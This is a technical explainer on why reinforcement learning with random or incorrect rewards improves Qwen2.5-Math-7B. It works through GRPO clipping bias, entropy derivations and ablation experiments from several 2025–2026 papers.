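# Why Reinforcement Learning with Uninformative Rewards Can Improve a Language Model: Clipping Bias, Entropy and Distribution Sharpening

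## The finding and the explanations offered for it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem. The program, called the verifier, compares each attempt's final answer with an answer key and scores it 1 or 0, and the training algorithm then makes the text that scored 1 more probable. Most open reasoning models now depend on this method. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the term comes from Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular.

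In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a group based at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters using rewards decided by a coin toss instead of a verifier. The model still gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 when trained with a working verifier. The usual explanation for why RLVR works, that the reward carries information about which attempts are right, can't account for the gain from random rewards. Researchers have disagreed since then about what caused it, and the disagreement centers on details of the training algorithm.

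### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and samples one. Researchers call this assignment the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in most of the work on random rewards, alternates between sampling answers with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights based on the rewards.

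In the first phase the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, draws $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at a question $x$. Each attempt is a rollout, and each receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage by comparing the rollout with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training pushes up the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of those with a negative one. If all the rollouts in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

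In the second phase the weights move, and the algorithm keeps track of how far. For the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

where $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the rollout before that token. The ratio starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more probable than when the model wrote it. GRPO then adjusts $\theta$ to increase the clipped objective:

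$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over questions and over rollouts sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The clip function returns the ratio if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer bound otherwise. Shao and colleagues used the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2.

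The effect of the minimum depends on the sign of the advantage. When $A_i$ is positive, the term grows with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond it, so it stops pushing the token's probability up. A token that began at a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before reaching this limit. When $A_i$ is negative, the term is flat below a ratio of 0.8, so it stops pushing the probability down. Clipping never blocks an update that would bring a ratio back towards the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

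Published versions of the formula differ slightly. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025), a study of RLVR results on problems that models may have seen before, divides each rollout's sum by its length and subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model. Shao and colleagues set that penalty to zero, partly because it would have confused the analysis.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

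Suppose a model produces four rollouts for one question, A, B, C and D, and only A and B reach the correct answer. A coin flip decides each reward, and A gets 1 while the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A's advantage is therefore $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and the other three each get $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update encourages A but discourages B, which is also correct, exactly as it discourages the wrong answers C and D.

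That was one of sixteen equally likely results of four tosses. Over all sixteen, A fares as follows.

| Result of the tosses | A's advantage | Outcomes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All four rewards equal | 0 | 2 |
| A alone gets 1 | +1.73 | 1 |
| A alone gets 0 | −1.73 | 1 |
| One other rollout alone gets 1 | −0.58 | 3 |
| One other rollout alone gets 0 | +0.58 | 3 |
| Two get 1, A among them | +1 | 3 |
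| Two get 1, A not among them | −1 | 3 |

The rows cancel in pairs, so A's average advantage is zero. The same is true for B, C and D, because the table does not depend on what any of them wrote.

Shao and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines, and the proof covers biased coins too. Subtracting the mean guarantees that the advantages in a group sum to zero. Tosses that ignore the answers treat every rollout alike, so every rollout has the same expected advantage, and $G$ equal numbers that sum to zero must each be zero. Without clipping, a token contributes $A_i \nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}$ to the gradient, the direction in which the weights move. Because the advantage is independent of the text, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

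$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}] = 0$$

Random rewards don't depend on correctness, so if 70% of the rewarded rollouts are correct, then on average 70% of the penalised ones are too, and their effects cancel. The fact that a mostly correct model is rewarded mostly for correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

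Other faulty rewards don't pose the same problem. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, pointed out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the random reward is the only one in the experiment whose advantages are independent of what the model writes. A reward for formatting favours well-formatted text. Even a reward for wrong answers can provide a useful signal. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the true ones, and that a rollout must produce an answer the program can extract before it can match any label.

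The zero-average argument leaves two ways for uninformative rewards to change the model. It covers only the unclipped objective, whereas GRPO uses clipping. It also describes only the average step, and hardly any of the individual steps in a training run are zero.

### The experiment

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that its developers had tuned for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, 1,024 in all, and the algorithm then made eight updates on batches of 128. Clipping can affect only the later updates, because every ratio equals 1 at the first. A run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

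The researchers changed only the reward, except that the incorrect-label runs used a subset of the questions. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on this set with one attempt per problem.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the commonest of 64 answers that the untrained model gave | 27.1 |
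| Incorrect labels | The same, but only on questions where the commonest answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | The rollout contains a non-empty answer box, which the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues call the random and incorrect rewards spurious because their correlation with correctness is zero or negative. Random rewards improved the model more slowly than the other rewards did. After 150 steps, the run with coin-toss rewards scored 65.0%, compared with 78.2% for the run with true labels.

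Rewards given at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all led to gains of roughly 15 to 20 points after an initial period of fluctuation, and only the speed differed. At 0.001, with 16 rollouts per question, only about one question in each batch of 64 has any non-zero advantage (calculated from the published batch sizes), yet the model still improved. At probability zero, its performance did not change, as the formula implies.

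The results diverged on two harder tests, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). The AIME has 30 questions a year, and the researchers averaged eight attempts at each. On the 2024 exam, training with true labels raised scores by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and random and incorrect rewards by 10.2 each. The 2025 exam appeared after the release of every model in the study. True labels still gave clearly the largest gain on it, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers warn that, with so few questions, differences under about 2 points may not be meaningful. On a third test, drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the published curves rise under every reward. However, the AMC gains given in the text of the first version are identical to those on MATH-500, which looks like a copying error,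 so those figures are best ignored.

The exact sizes of the gains on MATH-500 are also somewhat uncertain. In late May 2025, Interconnects reported earlier figures from the same project: gains of 24.6 points from true labels, 19.8 from format rewards and 15.8 from random rewards. Both these figures and those in the June paper show a large gain from random rewards, but in the June paper that gain is larger than the one from format rewards.

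Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. Its starting score of 49.4% came from its default prompt, under which only 78.9% of its responses contained an answer that the grading program could read. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts without any training and got scores between 55.8% and 68.8%. The best of the four was a paragraph of *lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler. It raised the score by 19.4 points, about as much as 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards, though not every nonsense prompt helped. Readable answers explain only part of these gains, since the prompt with the highest share of readable answers, 93.1%, scored 61.6%.

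Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such baselines in a critique of several reinforcement-learning papers. They argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which needs no weight updates. The objection is fair, and it makes the 21.4 points hard to interpret as new mathematical ability. But it doesn't explain how the training changed the weights so that the model does well with the default prompt.

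Shao and colleagues stated their explanation more firmly over time. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2025, they hypothesized that RLVR surfaced reasoning learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and left the exact mechanism to future work. The body of that version already contained a derivation of a bias from clipping, which they offered as a conjecture. By the February 2026 revision, they had moved clipping bias into the abstract as the explanation. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps it there and adds that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

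### What could move the model

A full explanation has to identify what changes the model when the reward is uninformative and what that change strengthens, because a change alone might just as easily make the model worse. Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination (test problems in the training data) and model strength as three competing explanations. They judge the question open, since the studies behind these explanations differ in prompts, clipping and models. But clipping and contamination could both be true, because clipping would explain what changes the model and contamination would explain what is strengthened.

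Clipping is the best-known explanation for how uninformative rewards could push a model in a consistent direction. The clipping window is proportional to a token's starting probability, so likely tokens have more room to rise than unlikely ones. Updates that would otherwise cancel out therefore leave a net drift towards tokens that were already likely. If this causes the gain, the gain should disappear when clipping is removed or when there is only one update per round of sampling, which gives clipping no chance to act. Repeated runs with clipping should also mostly agree with one another.

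A second candidate is a loss of policy entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. If a model's most probable answer is right more often than its average sample, then training that narrows the spread will raise its score, whatever the reward. If this explanation is right, accuracy should rise as entropy falls, other methods of lowering entropy should work about as well with no reward at all, and a run in which entropy rises should not improve. The first two candidates are easy to confuse because clipping may cause the narrowing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does lower entropy under random rewards but that neither causes the gain, because the clipping bias carries no useful signal and lower entropy does not in itself make a model more accurate.

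The third explanation is chance. Each update changes the weights even if the updates average to zero, so a run drifts, and some runs drift towards better performance. Shao and colleagues raise this possibility for their runs without clipping, a few of which reached high scores. If drift were the only cause, runs that differ only in their random seed would vary widely, some would get worse, and the average change would be near zero. Clipped runs at four different reward probabilities all improved, which is hard to reconcile with drift alone. However, the model's starting score was low, and a paragraph of filler could raise it by 19 points. Many small disturbances might also raise it, in which case drift could produce more gains than losses. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical and attribute the gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artefacts.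 In Oertell and colleagues' own experiments, random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation for which models benefit. They treat a random reward as a mislabelled true reward and calculate how much advantage the mislabelling diverts from correct rollouts. Once more than half of a group is correct, this amount shrinks as the correct share grows. Strong models on easy problems should therefore improve fairly smoothly, while weak models on hard problems should stall or fluctuate. But by the zero-average argument, correct rollouts receive an expected advantage of zero however strong the model is. Diverting less advantage can therefore explain steadier training curves, but some other effect is needed to explain why they rise.

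### What could grow

The explanations proposed for the second part share a premise, usually called distribution sharpening, that training moves probability towards outputs the model could already produce and adds no new ones. Shao and colleagues endorse this premise for RLVR at the compute scale of open projects. If it is true, the untrained model should solve about as many problems as the trained one when allowed many attempts at each, because it could already produce whatever the trained model writes. The explanations differ over which outputs gain probability.

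Shao and colleagues point to code reasoning as an explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python to solve a problem and predicts the program's output without running it, and its answers are more often correct when it does so. The share of responses that used code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If code reasoning accounts for the gain, then prompting the model to use code should raise its score without any training, rewarding only responses without code should shrink the gain, and models that lack a useful habit of this kind should not improve. The last prediction fits the study's Llama and OLMo models, which mostly failed to improve under spurious rewards. The researchers present code reasoning as a case study rather than a full explanation, and they found that a tendency to stop repeating text was also easy to elicit.

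Self-reflection is another possible explanation of the same kind. Some models already check or revise their own working in their output after pretraining alone, and training might make them do this more often. If so, self-reflection should become more frequent as accuracy rises under random rewards, including in models that never write code. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* does not test this.

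The remaining explanation is memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization* attributes the gains to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes an internal mechanism in which spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, gains should be large on problems that circulated before the model was trained and vanish on new problems of equal difficulty. Results on the two AIME exams roughly fit this pattern, but they cannot establish that memorization is the cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 questions are less similar to Qwen's pretraining data, and a habit such as code reasoning could also help less on unfamiliar questions, even if the model had memorized no answers.

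## What the mathematics says about entropy under random rewards

Several papers have tried to determine whether clipping causes the fall in entropy by deriving how much one training step should change entropy when the reward is random. The derivations explain fairly well why entropy falls, but they explain much less about accuracy.

### Entropy and the covariance rule

The entropy of a policy $\pi$ over a set of possible outputs is

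$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

where the logarithm is natural. The quantity $-\log\pi(a)$ is large for unlikely outputs and is often called surprise, so entropy is the average surprise. A model that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. At 0.7 and 0.3 the entropy is 0.611, at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.325, and a model certain of one answer has an entropy of zero. It makes no difference which of the two answers has the higher probability.

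Chen and colleagues define policy entropy over whole responses, while experiments usually report the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over positions. The proofs below mostly concern a single choice, where the two definitions agree.

If the probabilities change smoothly over time, then entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_a \frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}\big(1+\log\pi(a)\big) = -\text{Cov}\left(\log\pi,\ \frac{d\log\pi}{dt}\right)$$

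The 1 drops out because probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of entropy in the training of agents, includes this derivation. Entropy falls when the log-probabilities of already likely outputs grow fastest.

In a simplified form of the training algorithm, called natural policy gradient, each step raises an output's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The identity then becomes a rule that Cui and colleagues (2025) derived in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. With the step size $\eta$ written out, it is

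$$H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\ A(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the more likely answer's advantage is higher by 1. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.178$, so a step of size 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.018. If the less likely answer had the higher advantage, entropy would rise by about the same amount.

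The rule is apparently only a rough approximation in practice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with measured changes in entropy during training and found only weak rank correlations. The suggested reason is that the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas real training runs use a different optimizer. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying what could change entropy than for predicting it at each step.

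For a coin-toss reward, the rule predicts no change in entropy. The advantage is independent of the answer and averages zero, so its expected covariance with the log-probability is zero. But entropy falls in clipped runs with random rewards. Chen and colleagues say the rule misses this because it keeps only the terms proportional to $\eta$ and ignores clipping.

### Unclipped updates

Random steps that average zero can still change entropy on average. Let the two answers have probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $z = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$. A coin-toss reward is equally likely to move $z$ up or down by the same amount. Entropy as a function of $z$ is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at $z=0$, where the answers are equally likely. Near the peak the curve bends downwards, so the average entropy after a step is lower than before it. Far from the peak the curve bends upwards, so entropy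 rises on average. The average change is proportional to the square of the step, and therefore to $\eta^2$.

In their Theorem 4.1, Chen and colleagues prove the general version for a single choice among $|\mathcal V|$ options, with $G$ rollouts and no clipping:

$$\text{average change in } H = -\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\;\eta^2\,\Phi + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is of order $\eta^4$. The fraction comes from the appendix, which contains the proof; the main text leaves out the 2 in the denominator. The sign of the change depends on $\Phi$, which is calculated from the policy before the step:

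$$\Phi(\pi) = |\mathcal V| - 1 + \sum_a\log\pi(a) - |\mathcal V|\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Entropy falls on average if $\Phi$ is positive and rises if it is negative. When all options are equally likely, $\Phi$ equals $|\mathcal V|-1$. It is negative for skewed policies, where a few options hold most of the probability and the rest are very unlikely.

For two options, which Chen and colleagues call a two-armed policy, the formula reduces to

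$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If the more likely arm has probability 0.7, then $\Phi = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.847 \approx 0.66$. At 0.9, $\Phi = 1 - 0.8 \times 2.197 \approx -0.76$.

| Probability of the likelier arm | $\Phi$ | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Falls |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | Falls |
| 0.824 | 0 | None at order $\eta^2$ |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | Rises |
| 0.99 | −3.50 | Rises |

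At the threshold of 0.824, the bell-shaped curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. Its second derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\beta(1-\beta)\Phi$, which has the opposite sign to $\Phi$. This follows from the definitions, but Chen and colleagues do not give the calculation.

These changes are small. With 16 rollouts, a step size of 0.1 and a probability of 0.7 on the more likely arm, entropy falls by about 0.0002 on average, compared with 0.018 with the informative reward in the earlier example.

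Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 500 training questions and estimated $\Phi$ for each question to see which side of the threshold a real model is on. The estimate was negative for 358 questions. It is crude, because 64 responses are a tiny sample of the possible ones. Still, it suggests that without clipping, random rewards should raise this model's entropy more often than they lower it, as they did in the unclipped runs. If so, clipping must cause the fall in entropy in the clipped runs.

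### What upper clipping adds

The simplified update that Chen and colleagues analyse divides a sampled token's advantage by the token's probability. A rare token that happens to receive a reward of 1 can therefore become many times more probable in a single step. Such large increases spread probability out and raise entropy, and the upper clipping limit blocks them.

Their Theorem 4.3 gives an upper bound on the average change in entropy when this limit is active. The bound is the change without clipping plus a correction, which is negative if rare tokens would overshoot the limit often and by a lot. Entropy is then certain to fall on average if the correction outweighs the remainder and any rise from skewness combined. The theorem covers only one-token responses, sufficiently small steps and clipping at the upper limit alone.

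Chen and colleagues check these conditions with figures meant to resemble their training runs: 16 rollouts, a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a smallest token probability of $10^{-7}$ and a step size of $5\times10^{-7}$. They assume that clipping affects 0.1% of tokens, which would otherwise overshoot the limit by 10 on average. The correction is then about $-2.0\times10^{-7}$. Skewness can add at most $1.7\times10^{-8}$ and the remainder at most $3.4\times10^{-8}$, so entropy falls by at least $1.5\times10^{-7}$ per step.

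That check depends heavily on the assumed overshoot. A value of 10 means that the blocked tokens would have become about 11 times more probable on average, and the largest overshoot possible with these figures is 10.98. If the other figures stay the same, the ceiling is negative only when the average overshoot exceeds about 4.3 (calculated from the published bound). The step size is also doubtful, because $5\times10^{-7}$ is the optimizer's learning rate for the network's weights, while $\eta$ in the theorem scales a change in log-probability, and the two need not be similar.

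The published proof also appears to omit the term for the entropy gained from tokens that end up with more probability. It includes only the entropy lost when clipped tokens end up with less. The omission should matter little in a sharply peaked policy, because most of the lost probability goes to the top token. Given these problems, Theorem 4.3 is a plausible account of how upper clipping could lower entropy, but a weak guarantee that it does so in a real run.

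### The lower and upper limits

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the lower and upper clipping limits separately, writing them as $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. If both $\varepsilon$ values are 0.2 and a token's probability ratio has risen above 1.2, clipping blocks any further upward push but allows a downward one. A coin-toss reward makes the two equally likely before clipping, so on average training pushes the token's probability down. When the ratio has fallen below 0.8, clipping blocks only the downward push, so on average training pushes the probability up.

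The effect on entropy depends on whether clipping mostly affects likely or unlikely tokens. Making an unlikely token less likely concentrates probability and lowers entropy, and making it more likely does the reverse. So if clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

For random rewards with a symmetric distribution and natural policy gradient, Park and colleagues derive the change in entropy for a given context:

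$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\, \mu\nu\Big[\,p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid X] - H\big) - q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid Y] - H\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of tokens below the lower limit, $Y$ is the set above the upper limit, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the current policy produces a token from $X$ and $Y$ respectively. $\nu$ is the probability that the advantage is positive, $\mu$ is its average size when it is positive, and $d$ measures how often the model reaches the context. Each difference in round brackets is how much more surprising the clipped tokens are than average.

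The formula above comes from applying the covariance rule to the advantage that remains after clipping, which averages $+\mu\nu$ for tokens in $X$, $-\mu\nu$ for tokens in $Y$ and zero for all others. The rule predicts no change under random rewards only if it is applied to the advantage before clipping. The formula also shows why clipping can outweigh the effect of unclipped random steps. Once some tokens have left the window, the effect of clipping is proportional to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$.

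In a small example constructed here from the formula, the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 when the model wrote its rollouts, and after a few updates they have 0.90, 0.065 and 0.035. The ratios of the last two are now 1.3 and 0.7, so one is above the window and the other below it. Entropy is now 0.390. The lower limit contributes $0.035 \times (3.35 - 0.39) \approx +0.104$ and the upper limit $-0.065 \times (2.73 - 0.39) \approx -0.152$, both multiplied by $\eta d\mu\nu$, so their net effect is to lower entropy.

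The two tokens started out equally rare and moved equally far, but the upper limit has the larger effect because the token that rose now comes up more often. Updates act on log-probabilities, and on that scale the upper limit of the usual window is also closer to the starting point. A token reaches it after rising by 0.182 but must fall by 0.223 to reach the lower limit. Both points follow from the formulas and help to explain why the effects of the limits don't cancel when $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ are equal. They don't prove that the upper limit always has the larger effect, since that depends on how many tokens cross each limit. Park and colleagues observe that the upper limit dominates in training with random rewards, but they don't prove it either.

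They compared the sizes of the two effects directly, but with true rewards. Starting from checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, they made one ordinary update, copied the full state of the training run, and made the next update from that copy in four ways, with no clipping, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, and both limits. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Both effects had the predicted direction even though these updates used AdamW, a standard optimizer, rather than the simplified algorithms that the proofs cover. The relative sizes could differ under random rewards.

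### The assumptions behind the signs

The formula for the two limits does not by itself guarantee that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. Park and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that counterexamples exist. They checked the signs only by measurement, in one small Qwen model and one small Llama model trained with random rewards, and the estimates were always positive, as they must be for the argument to hold.

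The revised version proves the signs under a "heavy-head" assumption that one token holds nearly all the probability. That token can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% increase from any probability above $1/1.2 \approx 0.833$ would exceed 1. If the other tokens' combined probability is small enough, the top token also stays above the lower limit, so clipping affects only unlikely tokens.

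The proof applies only when the top token has a very high probability, at least about 98.7% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (calculated from the theorem). Park and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training, the top token's probability reached 99% at 63% of positions and 90% at 78% of positions. The proof therefore doesn't cover roughly a third of positions in this model. The model is least certain at these positions, so they probably account for most of its entropy.

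Other simplifications limit the result. The proof assumes that a single update, based on one sampled token, has pushed tokens out of the window, and that the sampled token was the top one. It also gives every token in every context its own adjustable number, whereas a real network shares its weights across contexts, so a change in one context affects others.

One experiment supports the assumption about the shape of the distribution. Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Clipping almost never occurred with the usual limits, so they narrowed the clipping window to between 0.98 and 1.02. Over 30 epochs of random rewards, entropy varied by less than 0.0001. The covariance rule also predicts this result, because a log-probability that is the same for every token has zero covariance with any other quantity.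 The fall in entropy therefore depends on the uneven distributions that pretraining produces.

### Why lower entropy does not yet explain higher accuracy

Suppose a model faces two questions and gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on each. The favoured answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Training then raises both probabilities to 0.9. Entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.325 on both questions. The chance of a correct answer rises from 70% to 90% on the first and falls from 30% to 10% on the second, so average accuracy stays at 50%.

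The formulas above contain no term for correctness. Under random rewards, they describe only how probability concentrates. Whether that concentration helps depends on how often the model already favours the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a strong model on easy problems can benefit from lower entropy, while a weak model on hard problems may put more probability on wrong answers.

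Park and colleagues describe the reduction of entropy as the consistent driver of training with random rewards, and the reported gains as a predictable consequence. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Entropy fell under random rewards in their Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues found large gains mainly in Qwen models. This suggests that a fall in entropy is not enough to produce a gain, though the comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and settings. Park and colleagues also found no clear relationship between entropy and average accuracy when they trained a model with true rewards under 15 combinations of clipping limits.

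According to Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues did find a relationship, fitting accuracy $R$ across many experiments with the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, where $a$ is positive, so accuracy rises as entropy falls. Such a curve can describe runs in which training concentrates probability on correct answers, but it can't hold for every question, because the two questions in the example above have the same entropy and different accuracies. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which compares training methods that use true rewards, reports that final accuracy did not follow the ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

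Entropy can also fall without any change in the distribution of final answers. A model can write the same solution in many ways, and experiments usually report entropy over every token, including those that affect only wording and layout. If training with random rewards only made the model settle on one phrasing, the measured entropy would still drop.

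## Experiments that remove clipping or change the algorithm

Three research groups tested the clipping explanation on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and reached different conclusions. The disagreement has continued through peer review. In papers published at the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, respectively, Chen and colleagues argued against the explanation and Shao and colleagues kept it.

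### Three ways to avoid clipping

Shao and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with three variants in which clipping never acts. All four used the data and prompt of the main experiment, with coin-toss rewards. The variants changed the usual round of 1,024 rollouts and eight updates as follows:

- The researchers deleted the clip function from the objective and kept the eight updates, so a token's ratio could move any distance from 1.
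- They enlarged the update batch from 128 rollouts to all 1,024, which leaves one update per round and gives clipping nothing to do.
- They cut each round from 64 questions to 8, which gives 128 rollouts and again one update.

In the main comparison, which ran for up to 650 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points with clipping, and the model wrote code in a growing share of its answers. None of the variants reproduced this pattern. Over 300 steps, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its rollouts rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as expected if clipping moves probability towards tokens that were already likely.

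Shao and colleagues then ran all four settings with several random seeds for 200 steps. Clipped runs improved consistently, while the unclipped settings gave no meaningful gain on average. Runs with one update per round stayed within a steady range, but runs without the clip function varied enormously, and a few reached high accuracy. They suggest that groups of 16 rollouts make each update noisy, and that without clipping these noisy updates can reinforce a useful pattern by chance. They plot only accuracy for these seeds, so it is unclear whether the high-accuracy runs also began writing more code.

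The runs with one update per round are a weaker test than they look, because they make an eighth as many updates per step. Their 200 steps contain as many updates as 25 steps of ordinary GRPO, and 650 steps contain as many as about 81 (calculated from the published batch sizes). Random rewards worked slowly with clipping too. With batches of 1,024, each update also averages over eight times as many rollouts, which cuts its random part by a factor of about 2.8 and leaves less drift that could move accuracy up or down.

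Deleting the clip function keeps the number of updates the same but creates a different problem. The gradient of the unclipped objective for one token is

$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t} = A_i\,\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

so a token whose ratio has climbed to 3 receives three times the push that it would receive at a ratio of 1. Deleting the clip function therefore removes the suspected bias and a safeguard against runaway updates at the same time. If its runs fail to improve on average, either loss could be responsible.

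### Rewards that rarely arrive

Clipping stayed on in all the runs at different reward probabilities. The published plot has one curve for each probability, and the curve for probability zero is flat. This control shows that the gains at other probabilities depend on the rewards and not on some other part of the procedure.

The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most puzzling. Only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward ($1 - 0.999^{16}$), and in nearly all of those, only one rollout gets it. That rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, while each of the other fifteen gets about $-0.26$. The mean absolute advantage over all rollouts is about 0.0077, compared with 0.97 for a fair coin (calculated from the GRPO formula).

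Once a token's ratio has left the clipping window, only advantages of one sign still act on that token, so the clipping bias is proportional to the average size of the advantage. If the probability ratios move by the same amount, the bias should be about 125 times weaker at a reward probability of 0.001 than at 0.5, yet Shao and colleagues found similar gains across the range. An optimizer such as AdamW would offset much of this difference, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This would also enlarge random drift, so the result fits clipping bias and drift about equally well. Repeating the run at 0.001 without clipping would help distinguish the two explanations.

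### Other algorithms

In a 2025 note, *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the whole algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from, using four methods and either true or random rewards.

Two of the methods have no clipping. RLOO (short for REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. For $G$ rollouts, its update is

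$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\left(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

The term in brackets equals GRPO's $R_i - \bar R$ multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and its update contains no probability ratio. REBEL treats training as a regression problem. It takes two answers to the same question and adjusts the weights until the difference between their changes in log-probability matches the difference between their rewards.

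The other two methods use clipping. GRPO takes its clipped objective from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains an additional network to estimate advantages. GRPO instead estimates them by comparing responses within each group.

RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy with true rewards and left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. With GRPO, accuracy rose on one seed and fell on another. Oertell and colleagues conclude that heuristics such as clipping and normalization make these algorithms deviate from the true gradient.

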